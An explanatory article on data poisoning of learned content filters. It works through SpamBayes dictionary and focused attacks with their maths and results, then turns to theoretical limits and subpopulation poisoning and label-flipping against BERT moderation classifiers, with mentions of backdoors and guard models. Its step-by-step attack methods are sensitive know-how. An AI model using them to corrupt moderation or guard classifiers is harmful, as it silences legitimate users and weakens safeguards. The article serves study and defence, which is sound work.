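# Data poisoning of learned content moderation and filtering systems

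## How learned filters work and where outsiders can reach their data

Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. An attacker can poison a learned filter for spam, abuse or other unwanted content so that it blocks acceptable content or lets unwanted content through. A learned filter decides whether to block, pass or escalate content using a rule fitted to examples, whereas older filters used rules written by people. Email providers use learned filters against spam, and social networks use them against fraud, harassment and violent material. Companies that offer AI systems use guard models, which are classifiers, usually language models, that screen the inputs or outputs of another AI system.

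All these filters learn from examples, and some of the examples come from the people whose content they judge. A spammer's mail, for instance, can end up in the email provider's training set. Researchers built the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against a program that generated signatures of computer worms, and an attack on spam classifiers followed in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

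Platforms rely on automated filters far more now than they did in 2017. According to a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Facebook said in 2017 that its use of AI against extremist posts was fairly recent, and platforms leaned much harder on automation in 2020, when the pandemic cut their human moderation staff. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union, 94.1% of them through automated systems with no human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). That figure covers all automation, so it probably includes matching against lists of known material as well as learned filters. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI tools handled half of its content review and that it wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans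 to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

### The path of one message

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual sequence on a large platform. When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known prohibited material. If nothing matches, the platform publishes the post, typically within seconds. Classifiers or user reports may then flag it. Software removes some flagged posts outright, and human moderators review the others, often after a delay. If a post is removed, its author can appeal and may get it restored. Email filtering has much the same parts, but the provider has to sort a message before the recipient sees it.

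The simplest parts of a moderation system involve no learning. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* explains that when a post contains a term on a keyword blocklist, the system can warn the author, refuse the post or silently flag it for a moderator. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known files, and platforms have long used it against child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. Platforms also look for near-copies, which is harder. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading image about public health. A screenshot of the image with a computer's menu bar on top carries the same misinformation, but another almost identical image has two changed words that make its headline accurate. The matcher has to be loose enough to catch the screenshot, but not so loose that it removes millions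 of harmless posts. Poisoned training examples cannot change a fixed list, which is one reason to use fixed lists for some decisions.

Filters also use the sender's history. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, described how Google combined hand-written rules, rules inferred by machine learning, clustering and a reputation system to give overlapping protection in the early years of Gmail. Two authentication schemes, SPF and DKIM, helped to establish that a message really came from the domain it named. For each source, such as an internet address or a domain, the reputation system counted spam and legitimate messages and turned the counts into a score. Mail from sources with a very low score went straight to spam. For other mail, the reputation system passed the score to the rest of the filtering system.

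The counts came from the automatic classifier's verdicts and from users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The rule learner also relied heavily on these clicks, so anyone who could produce enough of them could in principle influence both the reputation scores and the learned rules. Google had a good reason to accept this dependence. During a phishing campaign against one bank's customers, the sources and wording of the messages could change hourly. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a useful learner must adapt quickly to a fairly small number of samples, but such a learner also adapts quickly to a small number of planted samples.

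If the fake-shop advertisement matches no list and its author has no bad history, a learned classifier scores how likely the post is to break a rule. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses this prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, whose decisions become further training data. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company now compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before letting the model act, monitors accuracy afterwards, and leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people.

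*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems took down posts they should have left up and handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta's figures are averages from tests, so they could be accurate even if the employees are right about other languages. Appeals matter for poisoning because a reversed decision can become a corrected label. If no person reviews the appeal, an error planted by an attacker may survive and return to the training data as a confirmed label.

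### Scores, labels and errors

Training means choosing the rule that best fits a collection of labelled examples. A label is the answer attached to an example, here "prohibited" or "acceptable". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the common procedure as a minimisation:

f̂ = arg min [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ ρ(f) ]

Here x is an example, y is its label, and f(x) is the output of a candidate rule f. The loss ℓ is large when f(x) and y disagree, and the term λρ(f) penalises complicated rules. The sum runs over every training example, including any that an attacker wrote. Many learning methods also rely on the assumption that future content will resemble the training data. Attackers can easily violate that assumption, and Barreno and colleagues call coping with such violations the crux of secure learning.

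The filter blocks any content that scores above a threshold. A false positive is acceptable content that the filter blocks or flags, and a false negative is prohibited content that the filter lets through. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are prohibited.

| Threshold | Prohibited, blocked | Prohibited, passed (false negatives) | Acceptable, blocked (false positives) | Acceptable, passed |
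|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 270 | 8,730 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 8,910 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 9 | 8,991 |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter blocks only 1% of acceptable posts, but about 9% of the posts it blocks (90 of 990) are acceptable, because acceptable posts are much more common than unacceptable ones.

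TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate held for the removals of early 2026, roughly 2.3 million of them were mistakes. The percentage excludes false negatives because it covers only posts the systems acted on.

Some filters have two thresholds. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that researchers have often attacked in experiments, gives each message a score from 0 to 1. By default it passes messages up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam and labels the rest "unsure". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked unsure nearly as bad for the user as a false positive, because the user still has to sort it and so saves no time. On a platform, posts in the middle band would go to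 a queue for human review. An attacker who pushes enough posts into that queue can raise the operator's costs and delay its final decisions without changing any of them.

### Where outsiders write the training data

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, and a small one can be enough. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that an attacker with free control over a fraction β of the examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε once β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, the limit is about 0.99%, or roughly one example in a hundred. This is a worst-case result. Most real attackers cannot write examples and labels as they please, and how much they can do depends on how they reach the training data.

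The simplest way for an outsider to reach a filter's training data is to submit content. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get some messages into the victim's training set, which they call the contamination assumption. If an organisation retrains on all its incoming mail, anything the attacker sends enters the training set. If people label the mail by hand, the attacker's messages still enter, correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies. In their scenario, the attacker chooses the body of the message but neither the headers nor the label. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning without control of the labels clean-label poisoning and regard it as a realistic threat, since attackers often have no access to the labelling process.

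Outsiders can influence labels through feedback data, meaning the reports, appeals, corrections and votes that later serve as labels. Many Gmail users rarely or never reported spam, so the reports of those who did carried more weight. At Meta, software settles some user reports and human reviewers settle others, so a false report does not always get human review.

Platforms also pay people to label content. Meta explains in *How technology helps prioritize review* that reviewers mark which policy each item violates, and that these labels improve the models that search for harmful content. An outsider can reach this data by submitting posts that teach the model a misleading association even when a careful reviewer labels them correctly. An attacker with an accomplice among the reviewers would also control labels.

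Developers also train on public datasets, and an attacker with little money could control a fraction of such a dataset, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Developers also fine-tune models that others have trained, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. The supplier of the original model, or someone who tampered with it, may have planted a backdoor, which is a learned response to a chosen feature that stays unnoticed until the feature appears. Researchers have built backdoors that survive when the developer retrains the last few layers of the model on clean data, so careful data collection does not guarantee that the fine-tuned model is free of backdoors.

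Several organisations can also train one filter together through federated learning, in which participants compute updates on data they keep to themselves and send only the updates. A malicious participant can tamper with its update directly, without writing any poisoned examples. The NIST taxonomy calls this model poisoning.

### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion means altering a single item so that an unchanged filter misclassifies it, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. Barreno and colleagues point out that evasion is limited in practice because the spammer needs some way to learn whether the message got through, and because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. Google chose not to sort users' spam folders by score. Sorting would have helped people find and correct false positives, but spammers who tested their own messages could have read the scores too.

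Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, while the model trains, and it can change decisions on content that the attacker never touches, such as a competitor's ordinary email. It is slower and less certain, because the operator has to retrain on the planted material before the attacker's campaign begins. Retraining often on whatever got through the filter is a natural answer to evasion, but it gives a poisoner more chances to plant material in the training data.

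Barreno and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning as two versions of a game. In both, the defender moves first by choosing a learning procedure. An evader then chooses only the content that the trained filter will classify, while a poisoner also chooses how to shape the training data, and so influences the filter itself. Control over the later content can matter to a poisoner because a backdoor attack involves putting a chosen feature into training examples and then into the content meant to get through. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

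### Three axes

The classification that Barreno and colleagues proposed has three axes. On the axis of influence, a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only sends content to a filter that has already learned. Data poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. On the axis of security violation, an integrity attack produces false negatives and an availability attack produces false positives. On the axis of specificity, a targeted attack concerns one particular item and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of items, with many degrees between. That makes eight combinations, of which four involve training:

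| Causative attacks | False negatives (integrity) | False positives (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A seller mis-trains a marketplace's filter to pass one planned advertisement for a banned product | A company mis-trains a filter to block a competitor's product announcement |
| Indiscriminate | A spam network mis-trains a filter so that at least one of many versions of its campaign gets through | A group mis-trains a forum's filter until it blocks a large part of all ordinary posts |

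What the filter has already learned limits some of these attacks. The seller, for example, would send harmless posts that use words from the coming advertisement, hoping the filter learns to accept those words. This is harder when the advertisement depends on words the filter already associates strongly with spam.

False positives are difficult to cause without influencing a filter's training. Barreno and colleagues' main example is a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounce messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. They found few exploratory attacks of this kind on learning components, and suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it.

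NIST's taxonomy also uses "integrity" and "availability", but it divides poisoning attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "availability" mostly for attacks that degrade a model on all samples, and count targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations because they affect a small set of samples. Poisoning a filter to block one competitor's announcement is therefore an availability attack in the older scheme of Barreno and colleagues, but an integrity violation in NIST's. Conversely, NIST's taxonomy lists under availability poisoning an attack on detectors for industrial control systems, in which planted sensor signals cause the detector to miss real attacks later. Barreno and colleagues would classify this under integrity because the missed attacks are false negatives. NIST also describes a case between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning, called subpopulation poisoning,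 which changes decisions on everything from a chosen group. Naming the error and the affected content is safer than relying on either pair of labels.

### Why an attacker may want false positives

Spammers want false negatives because an advertisement has to arrive before it can earn anything. Attackers can use false positives to silence someone. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a firm competing for a contract that wants to keep rival bids from reaching the customer, and Barreno and colleagues that of a merchant who gets traffic to a competitor's web shop blocked as an intrusion. On a social network, an attacker could use the same method against a political opponent or a whole community. The victim may never find out, because most people rarely look in their spam folder and the sender of a missing bid has no particular reason to suspect the filter. Barreno and colleagues consider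 failures that users do not detect potentially more dangerous than those they do.

False positives can also help an attacker who wants nothing blocked. If enough legitimate mail lands in the spam folder, the user has to search the folder constantly or switch the filter off, and sees more spam either way. Users of a social network cannot switch off its filter, but the operator can respond to complaints by raising the threshold. In the invented example above, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would let through 250 more prohibited posts in every 10,000, without the spammer having to disguise any of them.

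## How poisoned examples shift a filter: the spam filter worked through

SpamBayes learns a rule made of word counts and a little arithmetic, so a reader can follow a poisoning attack on it from the planted message to the wrong verdict. Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008 because it relied entirely on learning and was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, two other open-source filters, used nearly the same algorithm and differed mainly in how they split messages into words.

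### From word counts to a verdict

During training, SpamBayes counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word. It then gives every word w a raw score:

P(w) = r_S / (r_S + r_H)

Here r_S is the share of spam training messages that contain w, and r_H is the share of legitimate training messages that contain it. A word scores 0 if it has appeared only in legitimate mail, 1 if it has appeared only in spam, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

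Raw scores are unreliable for words that have appeared only a few times. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, explained to fellow SpamBayes developers that a single score of exactly 0 or 1 would settle the verdict on a message, whatever the other words suggested. A spammer could have got any advertisement through by adding one word that the victim had only ever seen in legitimate mail, as Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, points out. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral value, using a formula by Gary Robinson:

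f(w) = [s x + N(w) P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the neutral value and s is its weight. In 2003 the defaults were x = 0.5 and s = 0.45. With these values, a word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else scores 0.84 instead of 1. The correction almost vanishes after a few dozen appearances, so it hardly hinders an attacker who can put a word in a hundred messages.

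To classify a new message, SpamBayes picks out the words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A word it has never seen scores 0.5. Padding a message with gibberish therefore has no effect on its score, according to Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, although the gibberish does bloat the filter's database. SpamBayes combines the remaining n words with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

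H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. If most words score close to 1, H is near 1 and S is near 0, so the message score I is near 1. If most words score close to 0, I is near 0. When a message contains strong evidence for both spam and legitimate mail, H and S are both small and I is about 0.5. SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is below 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure if I is in between.

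### How 101 messages change the scores

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages. The name of a small supplier appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and in one spam message, so its raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05. An attacker sends 101 messages that contain the name, and the victim trains on them as spam. The name has now appeared in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its raw score becomes

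(102/5,101) / (102/5,101 + 20/5,000) ≈ 0.83

The same attack changes a common word's score much less. If 500 legitimate and 50 spam messages contain the word, its raw score rises from about 0.09 to 0.23, and it still counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. The next table adds two rarer words and gives the scores after smoothing.

| Clean training messages with the word | Score before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
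|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (ignored) | 0.998 |
| 1 legitimate | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 20 legitimate, 1 spam | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 500 legitimate, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The scores of rare words move most because the filter has little earlier evidence about them. To lift a word's raw score to 0.5, the attacker must make the word as common in spam as in legitimate mail. That takes 20 attack messages for the supplier's name but 500 for the common word. But a rare word appears in few future messages, so corrupting its score affects little mail. Nelson describes this as the attacker's basic trade-off in choosing words.

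The balance between spam and legitimate messages in the training set matters too. Peters gave the example of a user who had trained a filter on 30,000 legitimate messages and only 100 spam messages. A word that had appeared in 100 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam had a score of 0.002. If it then appeared in one spam message, its score jumped to 0.75, because one message in 100 is a larger proportion than 100 in 30,000. Some real users had even more lopsided training sets, where one planted message could have done a lot of damage.

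An invented message illustrates how these changes affect the filter's verdict. Ten words in the message count towards its score, and each has the same history as the supplier's name. The attacker has sent 101 messages containing some of these ten words.

| Words in the attack messages | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 | Legitimate |
| 3 of 10 | 0.04 | Legitimate |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | Unsure |
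| 10 of 10 | 0.99 | Spam |

The attacker never altered this message. Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in SpamBayes. It scores each word separately, and it judges a message only by the words it contains, so a score based on very little evidence can still strongly affect the verdict.

### The dictionary attack

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing as many words as possible that are likely to occur in legitimate mail. The victim trains the filter on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, so careful labelling does not help. The attacker hopes the filter will then mark so much legitimate mail as spam that the victim switches it off.

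Nelson and colleagues took their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages that includes email from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, then added attack messages and measured how the retrained filter handled legitimate mail it had not seen. One version used the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word, which no real attacker could send.

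With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Nelson later repeated the experiment and found misclassification rates of 37% for the same list, 18% for the Aspell dictionary and 96% for the ideal attack. A shorter list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words reached 19%, slightly more than the Aspell dictionary, which has about four times as many words. The Usenet lists include slang and common misspellings that dictionaries omit. The results changed little with a smaller training set of 2,000 messages or a higher proportion of spam, and the attack hardly affected how SpamBayes classified spam.

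The poisoning rate of 1% understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were enormous. At 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. At 101 messages, the ratio would be roughly half that, so the attacker would still have written about three quarters of all the words in the training data. SpamBayes scores a word by counting the messages that contain it, so each attack message adds one to the spam count of each of 90,000 words.

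An obvious defense is to limit how many words the filter learns from any one message. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 words, though its creators had removed many attachments, so real mail may run longer. Nelson points out that an attacker can split the dictionary across more messages, but this would make the attack much easier to notice. With a limit of 5,000 words, the attacker would need 18 messages to cover the 90,000-word list once, and about 1,800 messages instead of 101 to make each word appear as often as it would without the limit. That would raise the poisoning rate from 1% to about 15%.

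### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a rival company's bid. The attacker guesses words that the message will contain, such as the names of the company, its products and its employees, and sends spam that includes them. The spam can be of ordinary length and can contain unrelated words to disguise its purpose.

Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of a target with a fixed probability. They sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, SpamBayes's classification changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

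Nelson obtained much stronger results in a later version. When the attacker knew half of the target's words and put 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000, SpamBayes marked the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. The later version fixed the share of each target's words that the attacker knew, which had previously varied by chance, and used only targets with more than 100 words. Short messages may be harder to block this way, perhaps because the attacker has fewer words to work with and cannot alter the ones in the header. The large difference between the results is also a reason not to treat the original paper's 60% as a precise estimate.

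Words that do not appear in the focused attack's messages become slightly less suspicious, because the total number of spam messages grows while the spam counts for those words stay the same. Most other mail therefore reaches the inbox as before, and a screening method that caught every dictionary attack message in a small test failed to detect the focused ones.

Both attacks assume that the victim labels the planted messages as spam. An attacker who can get some of them labelled as legitimate can also cause false negatives. Nelson tested this with messages that combined the header of a spam message with the text of ordinary mail. A user might not bother to mark such a message as spam, since it advertises nothing. SpamBayes then learns to treat the features of that header as signs of legitimate mail, so later spam with the same header is more likely to pass the filter. SpamBayes misclassified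 about 10% of this spam without an attack, but the victim saw almost 90% of it when the attacker controlled less than 10% of the training data. Because this attack depends on careless labelling, it is less generally useful than the dictionary attack.

### The dispute over whether spammers did this

Two years before these experiments, the anti-spam industry disagreed about whether such attacks worked against Bayesian filters, which combine word probabilities as SpamBayes does. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions tended to follow commercial interest. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other types of filter, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, said it had little effect.

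Some of the confusion came from the word "poisoning", which people also used for a form of evasion in which spammers add innocent words to an advertisement to get it past the filter. Paul Graham, who had helped to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that this would fail because the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for each recipient and spammers cannot know them. His argument is reasonable for evasion, where a few innocent words must outweigh the advertisement, but it does not hold for a dictionary attack, in which the attacker can include every word the victim might use.

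Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already found some evidence about false positives in 2004. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter, and the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming tried a different attack, intended to produce false negatives. He sent a Bayesian filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter recognised them as spam from their headers and automatically trained on its own verdicts. Each message added to the spam total without containing any of the usual spam words, so those words appeared in a smaller share of spam and their scores fell. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 planted messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical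 or defeatable".

The dictionary attack undermines the first half of that conclusion. It needed only 101 messages because each one directly raised the scores of tens of thousands of words, whereas the one-word messages only diluted existing scores. The second half holds up better, since a word limit would make the attack require far more messages. The advice to retrain regularly has a drawback, however. When a filter trains on spam padded with innocent words, those words no longer look innocent, so the padding stops working, but legitimate mail that uses them becomes more likely to be blocked.

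Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own experiment with Stern and Shepherd. Nelson reproduces four real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks. Three consist largely of unusual words, the fourth repeats its words more, and none advertises anything. Because they advertise nothing, they were probably not meant to evade a filter, but a faulty spam program could have produced them, and they are not evidence that anyone's filter got worse. Attackers later tried to mis-train Gmail's filter, using false user reports rather than dictionaries.

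### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Attacks on other learned filters follow the same pattern. The victim solves one optimisation problem, which is to find the rule that best fits the training examples. The attacker solves another around it, which is to choose planted examples so that the victim's best rule does the most damage:

maximise A(f̂) over D_p, where f̂ = arg min [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ ρ(f) ], summed over D and D_p

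D is the clean training data, D_p is the planted data, and A measures what the attacker wants, such as the number of legitimate messages the filter blocks. The second part is ordinary training, with the planted examples included in the sum.

Both levels are easy for SpamBayes because training is only counting, and adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word. Raising a word's score generally raises the score of every message that contains it, so the attacker's best choice is to include every word that might appear in the mail to be blocked. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail would include the whole language, while one who knows the exact message would include just its words. The dictionary and focused attacks therefore solve the same problem with different amounts of knowledge. Nelson adds that the solution is exact only for a simplified filter,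 because SpamBayes uses just the strongest words and raising one word's score can occasionally lower the message score.

When a filter's features interact, the attacker usually has to search for the most damaging example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to do this for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They took an example from one class and gave it the other's label. After training the classifier with this example included, they calculated which small change to the example would most increase the errors on a separate set of data. They made the change, retrained and repeated the process until the gain became negligible. This search can find a good solution but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

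Biggio and colleagues tested the method on artificial points and handwritten digits, and assumed that the attacker knew the victim's algorithm and training data. They acknowledge that knowing the data is generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. An attacker on a messaging platform also has to plant a message that someone could actually send, not just a point with the right coordinates.

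### The Kearns and Li limit

The two-level problem measures the damage to one particular filter. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* proves the more general limit mentioned earlier. For nearly any useful family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once the attacker controls ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh of the examples.

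The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. Suppose a filter has to learn which of two newsletters is spam. In the first situation, newsletter A is spam and makes up 10% of all spam, while newsletter B is legitimate and makes up 10% of all legitimate mail. The attacker controls one eleventh of the examples with each label, and uses them to plant copies of B labelled as spam and copies of A labelled as legitimate. The genuine copies of A make up 10% of the other ten elevenths of the examples labelled as spam, which is one eleventh of all the examples with that label. A and B are therefore equally common among the examples labelled as spam, and likewise among those labelled as legitimate.

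In the second situation, B is spam and A is legitimate, and the attacker plants the opposite copies. The training data are exactly the same as in the first situation, so the learner has to guess, even with more data or computing power. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail.

Deliberate errors limit a learner's accuracy much more than random ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many learners can reach any desired accuracy even if nearly half of the labels are wrong at random. In several models of learning with an adversary, however, the error essentially cannot fall below the attacker's share of the training data.

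Kearns and Li also showed that, given enough examples, a rule that disagrees with as few of them as possible will have an error rate below ε if the attacker's share is less than ε/4. This assumes that some rule in the family would classify everything correctly and that the learner has time to find the best one. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the guarantee limits the error to about 4%. In the dictionary attack, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail at about the same poisoning rate. The figures are not strictly comparable because real mail is messier than the theory assumes, but most of the damage seems to come from how SpamBayes learns rather than from an unavoidable limit.

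The limit applies to average error, so it reveals little about targeted poisoning. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail meets a 1% target even if that 1% includes every bid from one company. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who knows which item the filter will judge and can replace a fraction η of the training examples accordingly. They measured how often such an attacker could cause a mistake on a randomly chosen item. If a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the family of rules, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination.

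The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate the poisoned examples on one kind of message. If there are 100 unrelated, equally common kinds, the filter must learn about each from its own examples. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the training set can use all of it on the kind that includes the target, which gives them about 10% of the relevant examples. For a filter with a separate weight for each of tens of thousands of words, d is so large that this worst-case formula provides almost no guarantee at realistic poisoning rates. Real mail may be far from the worst case, but a low poisoning rate alone doesn't show that a particular target is safe.

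Poisoning can do more damage when no rule is perfect, as is usual in moderation, where people disagree about what a policy prohibits. Hanneke and colleagues showed that in some situations an attacker can then force any learner that uses no randomness to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule. If the best rule is barely better than a coin toss, the filter can be wrong nearly every time. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that choosing the rule partly at random avoids this, even if the attacker can see the random numbers. The extra error is then roughly √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a poisoning rate of 1% and d = 1, the simplest case, that is about 10%, compared with about 1% when a perfect rule exists. The hardest case in the proof is an item whose correct label is almost a coin toss, so borderline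 posts may be the easiest to target.

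## Poisoning aimed at particular posts, groups or phrases

Many text moderation classifiers are neural networks fine-tuned from a general language model such as BERT. The network converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar wording or meaning lie close together, and then draws a boundary between acceptable and prohibited posts. Unlike SpamBayes, a neural network can learn that a word is harmless in one kind of post and abusive in another, so an attacker can try to change its decisions on only one kind of post.

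*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with artificial points on a plane. One small cluster was poisoned with two false labels for every correct one. The boundary of a simple logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place, but a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the false labels. The same flexibility helps a filter judge some very rare kinds of post correctly, which it can do only by memorising a handful of examples, but it can memorise false labels just as easily.

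### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 posts, of which 50 are of the kind the attacker cares about. If poisoning makes the filter misjudge 45 of those 50, its accuracy falls by 45/10,000, or 0.45 percentage points. In general,

fall in overall accuracy = s·t + (1 − s)·c

Here s is the targeted kind's share of the test set, t is the fall in accuracy on that kind, and c is the fall on everything else. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) calls t the target damage and c the collateral damage. In the example, s is 0.5%, t is 90 points and c is zero.

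Chance alone can produce a fall of 0.45 points. If a filter is right 92% of the time and the operator tests it on a fresh sample of 10,000 posts each time, two results will typically differ by about 0.4 points even when the filter has not changed.

### Four forms of attack

| Form | What the attacker must control during training | What the attacker must control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The labels of some examples | Nothing |
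| Correctly labelled poisoning | The text of some examples, or which ones enter the training set | Nothing, unless the attack plants a backdoor |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Enough examples or labels from one group to outweigh the genuine ones | Nothing |
| Backdoor | Some examples that contain a chosen feature | Later posts, which must contain the feature |

The forms overlap. An attacker can flip labels to harm a subpopulation, for instance, or plant a backdoor with correctly labelled posts.

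### Flipping the labels of one group

In Jagielski and colleagues' study, the attacker can add examples with false labels to the training data, but cannot see the rest of that data or alter the posts that the finished filter will classify. The attacker also has a separate sample of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows what type of model the filter uses.

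Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning on a BERT model trained on 12,500 film reviews to tell positive ones from negative. They sorted the reviews into 100 clusters of similar texts and added mislabelled reviews to some of the clusters. When they added two mislabelled reviews for every genuine one in a cluster, accuracy fell by 50.6 percentage points on the worst-hit cluster and by an average of 30.3 points on the five worst. Accuracy on all other reviews fell by less than one point. The worst-hit clusters held about 130 reviews each, so the attacker planted roughly 260, or 2% of the training set. With one mislabelled review for every genuine one, the largest fall was about 20 points.

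These figures are for the most vulnerable clusters, and many others were harder to attack. The clusters were also based on how a model grouped the texts. In the experiments on other kinds of data, such clusters were usually easier to attack than groups defined by human categories such as age or race, which a real attacker is more likely to care about.

Gupta and colleagues tested poisoning on CivilComments, a public moderation dataset with 269,037 training comments. They grouped the comments by toxicity and by the identity they concerned, such as a religion or gender, then flipped two thirds of the labels in one group at a time. One group consisted of 314 non-toxic comments tagged "Buddhist". Flipping about 209 of its labels, less than 0.08% of the training set, lowered BERT Medium's accuracy on such comments by 82 percentage points, but lowered the much smaller BERT Tiny's by only 2. If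 accuracy on all other comments stayed the same, BERT Medium's overall accuracy would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points, even though the filter blocked most harmless comments tagged "Buddhist".

The smallest groups were hard to poison. Accuracy on them fell by only about 4 points on average, apparently because the models did not generalize from a few false labels to the whole group. Large groups were badly affected whichever model Gupta and colleagues used. But size may not be a reliable guide to vulnerability. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studied simpler linear classifiers and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found no link between the two. Attacks succeeded more often when some model could misjudge the group and still fit the clean training data almost as well as the original model did. Such a model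 is close to the original, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to produce it.

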